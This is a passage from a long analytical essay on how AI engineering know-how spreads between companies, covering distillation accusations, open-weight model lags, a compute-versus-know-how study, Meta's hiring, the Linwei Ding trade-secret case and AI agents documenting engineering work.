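Anthropic matched internet addresses and account data to the three companies, and says industry partners saw some of the same activity. Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic also accepts that distillation is a legitimate method, which frontier developers routinely use on their own models. Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune, placed the accusations in a long-running argument over the line between fraud and standard industry practice.

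If the counts are accurate and each exchange used about 10,000 tokens, as Lambert suggests, MiniMax collected around 130 billion tokens. That is over thirty times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1, and Lambert thinks even 100 billion could noticeably improve a model's post-training. By the same estimate, DeepSeek collected only 1.5 billion, which can't explain much of what it has achieved unless its exchanges were unusually valuable.

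Anthropic argues that distillation at this scale needs advanced chips, so that restricting chips restricts distillation too. The arithmetic gives only partial support. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token. For a student with 37 billion active weights and 130 billion tokens, that is

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (130 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.9 × 10²² operations,

or less than 1% of what Epoch AI estimates for R1. The follower needs far more computing power to pre-train the student beforehand and to carry out reinforcement learning afterwards.

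Distillation doesn't replace this reinforcement learning. A follower can learn from Claude's answers what a good answer looks like, but not which data Anthropic chose, which experiments failed, or how its engineers built the practice tasks and kept the model from exploiting them. It has to work these things out itself if it wants to surpass its teacher. Anthropic says that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Any follower would prefer a better teacher, but the switch is also consistent with MiniMax being able to copy each model and still needing another company to make the next one.

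### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models give outsiders their best view of the followers, because anyone can test them. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model had trailed the best closed one by an average of four months and 8 points on Epoch's index since January. Its earlier estimate, for 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

Most other estimates are longer. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in general capability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, covers only computer attack and defence. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two newer results, one on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

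| Source | Date | What it tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | General capability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks only | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Visual reasoning | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber tasks only | 6–7 months |

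Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag depends on a generous test. The test counts an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the simulated samples that represent uncertainty in the scores. If the open-weight model's best-estimate score has to be strictly higher, the lag is six months.

The index points favour the longer figure. The best scores in Epoch AI's data rose from about 142 in February 2025 to about 159 in April 2026, or roughly 15 points a year. At that rate, a four-month lag would be

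15 × 4/12 = 5 points,

while the measured gap of 8 points corresponds to 8 ÷ 15 × 12 ≈ 6.4 months. Even that may be too short. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train towards the public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. Lambert makes a similar complaint in Interconnects about another popular index, which he suspects doesn't represent the true frontier very well.

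The lag AISI measured also varied with the kind of task. On 70 short exercises, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 matched a model nearly seven months older. It kept pace with a stronger model until the eleventh of 32 steps and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked a particular skill or the ability to sustain a long plan, and it treats the long simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. Both lags were generally shorter than the six to ten months AISI had measured for most of 2025.

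Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well below the newest frontier models at these tasks. The Decoder took this as support for a new accusation by the American science adviser Michael Kratsios that Moonshot had distilled an Anthropic model. Uneven abilities are consistent with distillation, but a company that had concentrated on other skills would produce them too.

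These lags depend on when each company started, how many chips it had and when it chose to release, as well as on what it knew, so none of them measures how much know-how the followers lack. Epoch AI supposes that a training run takes three months. A follower with a four-month lag that waited for a rival's model to come out would then have one month to learn what the rival had done, test it and release the result. Followers that are really four months behind must have been doing much of the same work already.

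A follower can also match the leader's score by distilling a rival's model, in which case it may know less about training than you would infer from its score. But if it used a tenth of the computing power and no distillation, it may know more than the leader about using chips efficiently.

### The search for a "secret sauce"

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate computing power from company know-how statistically. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects. They estimated training compute as six operations per weight per token, and fitted the equation

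ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + δ + ν + ε.

Here y is the score corrected for guessing, and C is the training compute. All models from the same period share δ, which captures progress across the field, and all models from the same company share ν, the "secret sauce". The remainder for each model is ε. The left-hand side is the log-odds, which allows for extra points being harder to gain near the top of the scale.

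The value of β came out at 0.79, so ten times the compute raises the log-odds by 0.79. The researchers can use this to express any other advantage as an amount of compute. Models from the last period, for example, had an advantage of 0.69 over those from the first, which is worth

10^(0.69 ÷ 0.79) ≈ 7.5

times as much compute. Across the whole sample, compute accounted for 32% of the variation in scores and the company for 14–18%. Almost half belonged to the individual model.

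At the frontier, compute mattered much more. Between the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last, GPT-4.5, the score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. The equation attributes +2.9 of this to compute, which grew about 5,000-fold, +0.7 to shared progress and +0.3 to the companies. The individual models contribute −1.3, which means that GPT-4.5 did worse for its size than the equation predicts. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier, and that the secret sauce mainly helps companies make small models efficient. Among smaller models, some companies needed up to 61 times less compute than others.

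This study is the best statistical evidence that computing power is the barrier, but it is weakest on the companies that matter most. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training compute, so the researchers used a website's estimates. The estimate for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, eight times Epoch AI's speculative figure for Grok 4. If the true number were a tenth of that, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, and more than half of GPT-4.5's odd shortfall would disappear. Compute would still be the largest contributor, as it was when the researchers left out every model with such an estimate. But OpenAI's company effect is 0.81 with a standard error of 0.69, so it could be equivalent to ten times the compute, or it could be zero.

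The study also excludes ten reasoning models, including o1, because their performance depends on the computing power they use while answering, which the data don't record. When the researchers put them back, compute was still the largest factor at the frontier but less dominant, and reasoning models have since become the frontier.

The study's definition of compute is also a problem. It counts six operations per weight per token, so it includes only the training a company completed. When Meta's faster recovery system nearly doubled the useful training time on 100,000 chips, this measure would have counted the whole gain as extra compute, although it came from engineering. The measure therefore counts the results of much of the know-how described in the previous section, such as keeping chips busy and restarting quickly, as computing power.

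Distillation distorts the comparison in the other direction. The study's example of an efficient small model is Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model and distilling from it. The equation counts only the compute used to train the small model, so the contribution of the larger model's compute looks like Nvidia's secret sauce. This probably explains some of the 61-fold difference between companies.

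The most interesting result from Mertens and colleagues may be the variation within companies. They compared models from the ten main developers and found that, after allowing for company, period and compute, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Some of this spread comes from models built for special purposes, and some must be error in the data. But if a company's advantage were a short list of secrets that all its teams could use, its models should resemble one another more. The spread fits better with know-how specific to particular projects, and with runs that go slightly wrong without anyone noticing.

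### What followers spend on experiments

Epoch AI finds that followers such as MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. If leaders' secrets leaked quickly and completely, these companies could skip most of the research and put nearly all their computing power into a final run. Epoch AI concludes that spillovers aren't enough to remove the cost of experimenting.

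This finding supports the compute view in one way, since experiments use chips and followers have fewer of them. But those experiments produce know-how, so a shortage of computing power is partly the same thing as a shortage of know-how. Hugging Face needed its own trials to find that a published data recipe didn't suit SmolLM3. A company with plenty of chips can find out for itself what its rivals won't tell it, just as governments with enough money rebuilt the knowledge they needed for a bomb.

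Epoch AI's figures don't separate spending on rediscovering what leaders already know from spending on trying something new. This limits what anyone can infer from them, because a follower that knew everything the leaders know would still need experiments to get ahead.

If a follower spends a share s of its computing power on experiments, and perfect knowledge made all of them unnecessary, its final run could be at most 1 ÷ (1 − s) times as large, or four times as large if s is three-quarters. A rival with ten times the chips that still spent three-quarters of its computing power on experiments would have a final run two and a half times the size of the follower's enlarged one, which is consistent with the view that computing power is the barrier. But lacking the know-how would shrink the follower's final run as much as losing three-quarters of its chips.

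## What moves when researchers and documents move between companies

A follower can avoid some of those experiments by hiring people who have already run them for a rival. Recruitment is therefore a reasonable test of the two preceding views. If much of the missing know-how is tacit, experienced researchers should bring a company something it couldn't get from papers, stolen files or a bigger budget. If chips are the main barrier, a company that already owns plenty of chips should gain little from hiring these researchers. Meta ran something close to this test in 2025, at enormous expense, although it changed several other things at the same time.

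### Meta before and after the hiring

Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed when they were released in April 2025, even though the company wasn't short of chips. Six months earlier, Mark Zuckerberg had told investors that Meta was training them on more than 100,000 Nvidia H100s. Meta had entered a specially tuned version in a popular ranking where users vote between chatbots, and the version it released came far lower. DeepLearning.AI's *Life After Llama* reports that critics also accused Meta of training on benchmark answers, which Meta denied. The company then postponed Behemoth, a much larger model it had announced alongside the others.

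Many experienced people had already left. Business Insider reported in May 2025 that eleven of the first Llama paper's fourteen authors had gone. But two of them had left in 2023 to found the French company Mistral, and Llama 3 still did well the following year, so the departures alone can't explain the failure.

In June 2025 Meta spent $14.3 billion on nearly half of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. An internal memo that CNBC published on 30 June listed eleven recruits, seven from OpenAI and most of the rest from Google and Anthropic. Between them they had worked on pre-training, reasoning, synthetic data, images, voice and the software that runs finished models, so Meta was hiring something closer to a team than a few separate experts.

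Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though he had a reason to make his rival look desperate. Meta's technology chief replied that only a few very senior people had received such offers. Bloomberg reported that Meta offered the head of Apple's model team a package of more than $200 million over several years. Nobody has published the contracts.

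Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ranked it fourth on an index that combines many tests (*Muse Spark*, 2026). By July, its successor, Muse Spark 1.1, scored eight points higher, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026). The two sets of scores use different scales, since the original Muse Spark has 52 in one and 43 in the other. The April score for Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's best released Llama 4 model, comes from eWeek's *Meta Debuts ‘Muse Spark’ AI, Challenging Rival Models From OpenAI, Google*.

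| Model | Developer | April 2026 index | July 2026 index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 18 | |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 52 | 43 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | Above 52 | 51 |
| GLM-5.2 | Zhipu AI | | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5, the July leader | Anthropic | | 60 |

In July, Meta was level with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model at least three months old, and nine points behind the leader. Meta had gone from embarrassment to the second rank in about a year, though it acknowledged gaps in coding and in long tasks for AI agents.

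### Other reasons Meta might have improved

Meta had more computing power by then. Its capital spending rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to about $72 billion in 2025, though much of that paid for things other than training models. But Meta also said, in a blog post that Fortune (2026) summarised, it had rebuilt its training methods over nine months and could now match Llama 4 Maverick with "over an order of magnitude less compute".

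Nobody outside Meta has checked this claim, but it allows a rough calculation. If Amodei is right that the cost of a given capability falls fourfold a year, ordinary progress would explain a factor of four between April 2025 and April 2026. A tenfold improvement leaves

10 ÷ 4 = 2.5

for Meta to have gained on the field. Part of that must be recovery from a bad starting point, since Maverick was hardly the most efficient model of its day. The nine months begin almost exactly when the recruits arrived, which is the best evidence that they made a difference.

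The reorganisation could have helped even if the recruits had brought no secrets. A new division with Zuckerberg's backing could ignore old arguments and escape the interference by senior staff that Lambert warns about. Because Meta gave the recruits authority as well as the work, nobody can separate the effect of their knowledge from that of their authority.

Useful ideas had also become public. Llama 4 Maverick, which wasn't a reasoning model, came out less than three months after DeepSeek's R1. A year later, the method for training reasoning models was widely known. Reasoning raises scores on the index, so some of the jump from 18 to 52 comes from a technique that Meta could have learned by reading. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that the new division was also distilling from open-weight models by Google, OpenAI and Alibaba.

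Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 had the same July score as Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, although Zhipu has far fewer chips than Meta and no comparable recruits from American laboratories. This suggests that the hiring wasn't essential to Meta's result. The hiring probably saved Meta time, but the record doesn't show that the recruits knew anything Meta couldn't eventually have found out.

The episode is stronger evidence against the view that chips are enough. In April 2025 Meta had one of the largest clusters in the world and a record of publishing good models, but it still fell well behind.

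### Companies founded by former staff

People who leave to start a company take their experience with them but leave behind the software, the data and most of their colleagues. The table's standard for comparison is a model roughly as good as the original GPT-4 on the developer's own published tests. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The compute figures below are also rough estimates.

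| Company | Began | Where its leading researchers had worked | Model near GPT-4's level | Months taken | Operations in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | March 2022 | DeepMind | Inflection-2.5, March 2024 | 24 | About 10²⁵ |
| xAI | March 2023 | DeepMind, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft | Grok-2, August 2024 | 17 | About 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Mistral | April 2023 | DeepMind, Meta | Mistral Large, February 2024 | 10 | About 10²⁵ |
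| DeepSeek | July 2023 | Mostly Chinese universities and companies | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 17 | About 3 × 10²⁴ |

The first three companies each caught up within two years, using about as much computing power as OpenAI had used for GPT-4, or somewhat less. Mistral was the quickest, at ten months, and its founders had recently built models of the same kind. But Mistral Large was also the weakest of the four models, so that figure slightly overstates how quickly Mistral caught up.

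The companies' later progress depended more on chips. xAI built a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis in about four months and used it for Grok 3, which was among the best models in the world when it came out in February 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for Grok 3 is roughly fifty times its estimate for Mistral Large. Mistral kept releasing respectable models, but none matched the leading ones. The two companies began a month apart with founders of similar background, so this is about as close to a controlled comparison as the industry offers, though it is still a loose one because Mistral chose to specialise in small, cheap models and xAI went on hiring. Still, it suggests that a few experienced people can make a company competent within a year or so, and that its progress after that depends on money.

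DeepSeek is the exception. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution looked up the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers in 2025 and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. Yet DeepSeek took no longer than xAI to reach the second rank of AI companies, and used about a tenth of the computing power. The hedge fund that founded it already had thousands of chips and people who knew how to run them, and DeepSeek could also read everything that Meta and Mistral had published. Still, a company can evidently get that far without hiring many people from the leading companies.

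Inflection failed mainly because too few people used its chatbot, not because it lacked money or know-how. It had raised about $1.5 billion and built a good model. Most of its staff had gone to Microsoft within weeks of Inflection-2.5's release.

### The files Linwei Ding took

Documents have moved as well as people, and one case went to trial. Linwei Ding, a mid-level engineer at Google, worked on the software that makes thousands of chips act as one supercomputer. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleged that he copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. During that time, he was negotiating with one Chinese company and preparing to found another, Zhisuan.

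Prosecutors sorted the alleged trade secrets into seven categories, covering Google's own TPU chips, the systems it builds from purchased GPUs, a custom network card, and the software that connects everything. The software items are design documents, and source code is not listed in any category.

In its coverage of the trial, The Wire China reported that Ding had uploaded over 14,000 pages, of which the government treated 2,425 as containing trade secrets. He had pasted text and screenshots into a notes program and saved the notes as PDFs, which removed the author names and folder locations that Google's monitoring software used to spot leaks. Losing those details would also have made the files less useful, since a reader with a question couldn't tell whom to ask or what else to read.

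In November 2023 Ding told investors in Beijing that fewer than ten people in the world could build a computing platform on the scale of Google's, and that he was one of them. He also circulated a document among Zhisuan's staff stating that they need only "replicate and upgrade" the platform. The outcome of his trial depended partly on whether this was plausible. The prosecution said its experts had shown that the files let him "skip huge parts of the design process", which had taken Google over ten years (Bloomberg Law, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). Steve Novak, an engineer testifying for the defence, accepted that some of the information would be valuable to competitors but said it couldn't be used to copy the data-centre technology (Miller, *Google supercomputing tech couldn't be copied using stolen docs, US jury hears*, 2026).

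Both sides paid their experts, and the two claims are compatible. A team with the files would know which components Google had chosen, how they communicated and what performance to expect, so it could rule out many designs that don't work. Klaus Fuchs's papers helped Soviet physicists in roughly the same way, but the physicists still had to repeat the work. To use the chip specifications, Ding would have needed engineers to turn them into a complete design and a factory to make the chip. His programmers would still have had to write and debug the software described in the design documents. Those documents might explain how a cluster recovers from a failure, but engineers learn which faults matter by running a cluster.

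Chinese companies seem to have doubted how well Google's know-how would transfer. A recruiter told Ding that one prospective employer thought Google's staff might not adapt well elsewhere because Google's internal systems were so self-contained and mature. A venture capital firm turned down his first Chinese company because the pitch left out too many technical details for the firm to judge whether the plan would work.

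Zhisuan had two full-time employees and one part-timer when the FBI searched Ding's home in January 2024. The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the files to anyone. The case therefore shows very little about what a competent team could have done with them.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. The jury had to find that the documents contained trade secrets, but it didn't have to decide whether anyone could build a supercomputer from them. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as finding no indication at trial that Ding's colleagues in China had links to the government. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports that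 on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution.

The Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage counts, according to AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and MiraclePlus, the start-up programme that it says financed Ding. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies having invested.

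### xAI's suits over departing staff

xAI accused OpenAI of getting its secrets by hiring its people. It sued in September 2025, claiming that former employees had taken source code for its Grok chatbot and other confidential information to their new jobs. It had separately sued one of its engineers, Xuechen Li, who had intended to join OpenAI.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secrets case against OpenAI in February 2026. In the order quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she wrote that xAI had pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who had left xAI for OpenAI at around the same time. xAI then filed a narrower complaint about Li, which the judge dismissed permanently on 15 June. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), xAI had failed to show that OpenAI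 had persuaded Li to disclose anything confidential, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so.

The case never reached trial, so these rulings concern only what xAI alleged and leave open whether any code moved. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), Lin held that asking a new recruit to talk about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft. That reasoning matters more for tacit knowledge than the outcome does, because most of what the Glasgow physicists learned from Checkhov came out in conversations of this kind.

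When Ding's prospective business partner asked whether Google's internal library was confidential, Ding answered that the documents were, but that "knowledge is not" once a person has left the job. He was wrong to think this excused copying the documents, but it describes fairly accurately what an employer can control. Google's employment contract required departing staff to return every confidential document and forbade them to use confidential information for anyone else. It is easy to check a computer's activity logs for copied documents, but nobody can check whether an engineer is using confidential information when he has a feeling that a certain approach won't work.

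### Non-competes, paid leave and passports

An employer that can't stop former employees from using what they remember may try to stop them from working for a rival through a non-compete clause, a promise not to join or start a competing business for some time after leaving. California has refused to enforce such clauses against ordinary employees since 1872, and since January 2024 its law has applied even to agreements signed in other states. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission tried to ban nearly all non-competes nationwide, but a Texas court blocked the rule and the commission dropped its appeal in 2025. The failure of the national ban changed little for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, because all four are headquartered in California.

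The law professor Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's refusal to enforce non-competes helped Silicon Valley overtake the computer industry around Boston, where employers could enforce them. Engineers who changed jobs carried tacit knowledge with them, and each company lost some secrets but gained from everyone else's. Meta's summer hiring would have been much harder if non-competes had made its recruits wait a year before joining.

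British courts will enforce a non-compete if they think it reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, which is based in London, was holding some departing staff to non-competes of six months, or a year for senior people, and paying them not to work. Most estimates put open-weight models less than a year behind the frontier. By the time a researcher held for a year starts a new job, rivals may have published or rediscovered the tricks used in the last model he worked on. His judgement about which experiments to trust should last better, although he will be a year out of practice.

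Governments can restrict researchers' movements more than employers can. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials reportedly feared that they might reveal confidential information or that American authorities might detain them. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had been made to hand in their passports. Neither the government nor DeepSeek has published such rules, so it is unclear how many people they cover. Travel restrictions prevent researchers from taking jobs abroad and from making short visits like those Collins's laser builders relied on. They also prevent researchers from learning from others abroad, for example at a conference in California.

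Pay is the remaining method of keeping employees, and probably the most common. Companies grant shares that employees receive only if they stay, but a rival that wants someone badly enough can replace the shares they would lose by leaving. This may partly explain the size of Meta's offers.

### One person or a whole team

No public case isolates the effect of a single hire on a frontier model. Even the most expensive recruits joined labs with hundreds of other people, and the companies don't say who contributed what. The better-documented cases suggest that how much a hire transfers depends on what the new employer already has.

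A company with good infrastructure and competent staff may lack only one idea, or the confidence that an approach works at full scale. One person can supply that in an afternoon, much as a visitor could tell a laser builder to shorten a wire. Meta could use its recruits quickly because it already had chips, data and thousands of engineers. Ding proposed to supply nearly everything himself, although he had specialised in one part of the system. The British scientists who returned from Los Alamos had the same difficulty, even as a group.

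Moving a whole team doesn't guarantee quick results either. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff of about seventy, who had just built a model close to GPT-4. Their first large model for Microsoft, MAI-1-preview, appeared 17 months later and entered the chatbot ranking in about thirteenth place. Mustafa Suleyman, who had led Inflection and now ran Microsoft's consumer AI division, later said that Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had limited how large a model it could train. That restriction may explain the slow start more than any lack of know-how.

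How much knowledge stays behind also matters. Half of xAI's twelve founders had left by February 2026, according to TechCrunch. Five months later, Artificial Analysis scored the company's Grok 4.5 three points above Muse Spark 1.1. Enough of what the departed founders knew was by then in xAI's software, its Memphis cluster and its remaining staff for the company to stay competitive.

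## The case that AI engineering makes know-how explicit

Companies have a new reason to write down what their employees know, because an AI agent can use only what it can read. Agents also lower the cost of writing it down. If both effects are large, more of a frontier developer's know-how should end up in files that a newcomer could read.

### How much of the engineering AI does

The companies doing this work supply most of the figures, and nobody outside has audited them.

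| Measure | Earlier value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026 |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026 | 26% in August 2026 |
| Days of agent work per day of human work in OpenAI's research organisation | Below 1 before June 2026 | 3.1 in mid-August 2026 |

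Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* counts the lines going into production software that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The count probably misses some of Claude's lines, and the lines not attributed to Claude include code that other programs generated automatically. The count also doesn't account for the difficulty of the work. Anthropic says that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

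The 26% comes from an index that Anthropic introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large chunks of the work under close direction, and "leads" at AL4, completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index by sampling about 15,000 tasks from its records for July 2026 and sorting them into 542 categories. Claude then studied how people did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude gave the ratings, so Claude was grading its own contribution.

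OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and judge the results. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

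Newer figures for Anthropic came out in October. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs* reports that by August, agents worked six times as many hours as the employees directing them. But these agents spent around 80% of each session waiting for a person to respond. If the count includes that waiting, six hours of agent time may contain little more than one hour of activity.

Staff opinions are even harder to interpret. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, cites earlier research in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. Redwood Research was also sceptical in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees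 4x more productive*, because it guesses that making researchers about five times as fast would be enough to double the overall pace of AI progress.

METR has since spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic from the inside. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (range 1.5 to 2.8), and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Researchers still used the models mainly as assistants. So AI already does a large share of the engineering, but probably a smaller share of the most important work than counts of lines of code suggest.

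### Why people leave know-how unwritten

In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000), the economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray complained that their colleagues were calling almost anything unwritten "tacit". They argued that people could write much of it down but don't because it isn't worth the trouble. They also described groups that have a manual but no longer open it because every member has absorbed its contents. A visitor never sees the manual in use and wrongly concludes that the group's knowledge is tacit.

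Cowan, David and Foray treat writing knowledge down as an investment. A group first needs shared terms and some model of what it is describing, which take a lot of work to develop, but each further instruction then takes little. The investment is most worthwhile when many people need the knowledge, staff change often, and the knowledge stays valid for a long time. Knowledge in frontier engineering has often not stayed valid for long, since a careful guide to one cluster may be useless once the next generation of chips arrives.

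The sum can be set out roughly as follows. Writing something down pays if

n × p × b > w + m,

where n is how many times the need will come up again, p is the chance that whoever needs the note finds it and can use it, b is the time it then saves, w is the time it takes to write, and m is the time it takes to keep up to date.

In an invented example, an engineer would need two hours to write up an obscure fault in a training cluster and another hour to keep the note current. The fault will return four times, a colleague will find the note one time in three, and it will save an hour and a half each time it is found. The expected saving is 4 × ⅓ × 1.5 = 2 hours for three hours' work, so the engineer is right not to write the note, and the fix stays in her head.

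Agents change nearly every term. An agent starts each session with no memory of the last one unless someone supplies a record. Agents also run more experiments, so the fault might come up twelve times. The software can load the note or a pointer to it automatically, which might raise p to 0.9. An agent can draft the note from the record of the repair, so the engineer spends only half an hour in total, checking it. An hour of an agent's time is worth less than an hour of hers, but if we suppose that each use saves the equivalent of only fifteen minutes of her time, the note still saves the equivalent of 12 × 0.9 × 0.25 = 2.7 hours, more than five times the half hour she spends on it.

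This calculation applies only to knowledge that somebody can put into words. In 2002, Björn Johnson, Edward Lorenz and Bengt-Åke Lundvall objected to the economists' account, arguing that codifying a skill usually captures only part of it. A language model that writes documentation cheaply doesn't remove that difficulty, but it does remove the excuse of having no time, and lack of time probably explains many of the gaps in AI companies' documentation.

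### Writing for agents

In August 2025, three OpenAI engineers started with an empty code repository and decided that nobody would write any code by hand. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote everything, including the tests and documentation. Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering* that after five months the repository held about a million lines and the product had hundreds of users inside the company. He estimates that doing the work by hand would have taken ten times as long.

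*Harness Engineering*, a commentary with the same title on Martin Fowler's software website, uses "harness" for the tools and practices that keep agents in check. Much of this harness is written knowledge. Lopopolo writes that anything an agent can't access while it is running "effectively doesn't exist", and that includes chat threads, Google Docs and whatever people remember. If the engineers settled a design question on Slack, someone had to add the decision to the repository.

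The team began with one long instruction file, which failed because it crowded out the task, gave everything equal weight, and went out of date without anyone noticing. The engineers replaced it with a table of contents of about 100 lines that points to a folder of design documents, plans and quality ratings. Plans for complex jobs include a log of progress and decisions. An agent regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code and proposes corrections. This system lowers the m in the sum above, though the long file's failure shows that more writing isn't always better.

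The repository also contains skill files. Each one gives instructions for one kind of job, sometimes with small programs attached, and the agent loads it only for that kind of job. When written advice proved too weak, the engineers turned it into an automatic check that blocks code that breaks a rule. The error message includes instructions for fixing the code. A preference that a senior engineer once raised repeatedly in reviews now applies to every change.

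An agent quickly exposes the kind of gap that delayed Collins's physicists: things an expert doesn't think to mention. When Codex failed, the engineers asked what was missing, had Codex add it, and tried again. The Glasgow group needed a year to find such gaps, but an engineer can watch an agent fail several times in an afternoon, and each failure hints at something the team knows but hasn't written down.

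This is one team's account of its own success with an ordinary software product. The engineers had no old code full of forgotten decisions, and they favoured well-known technologies that models handle well. Lopopolo warns that the results depend heavily on this repository's structure and tools, and that nobody knows how such a codebase will hold up over years.

The evidence from model training itself is less direct. OpenAI reports that several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance has fallen in 2026, one team has stopped holding them, and researchers post fewer questions in one of the main channels for technical help. These sessions served the same purpose as telephoning a laboratory that had a working laser. Agents can evidently now find many of the answers in code, logs and documents, which means that much of the helpers' knowledge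 could be recovered from records.

Agents also leave better records than people do. An engineer who fixes a crash may leave only one changed line, while an agent leaves a transcript of its commands and their output, usually with some stated reasoning. When an upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the debugging option responsible in about two hours by testing one setting at a time. The transcript of such a search also lists the harmless settings, which people rarely write down. In another Anthropic project, several agents worked in parallel on a safety research problem and shared their findings as they went. They could do this only in writing, so they partly documented the project in the process.

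Anthropic's index is a by-product of the same habit. The company could sort its research into 542 categories because it had enough written records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, for Claude to reconstruct who does what. The index doesn't explain how to do the research, but few organisations have such a detailed list of their work.

### Developers who knew their code too well

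The best experimental evidence that unwritten context matters to AI dates from when agents were much weaker. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (July 2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools.

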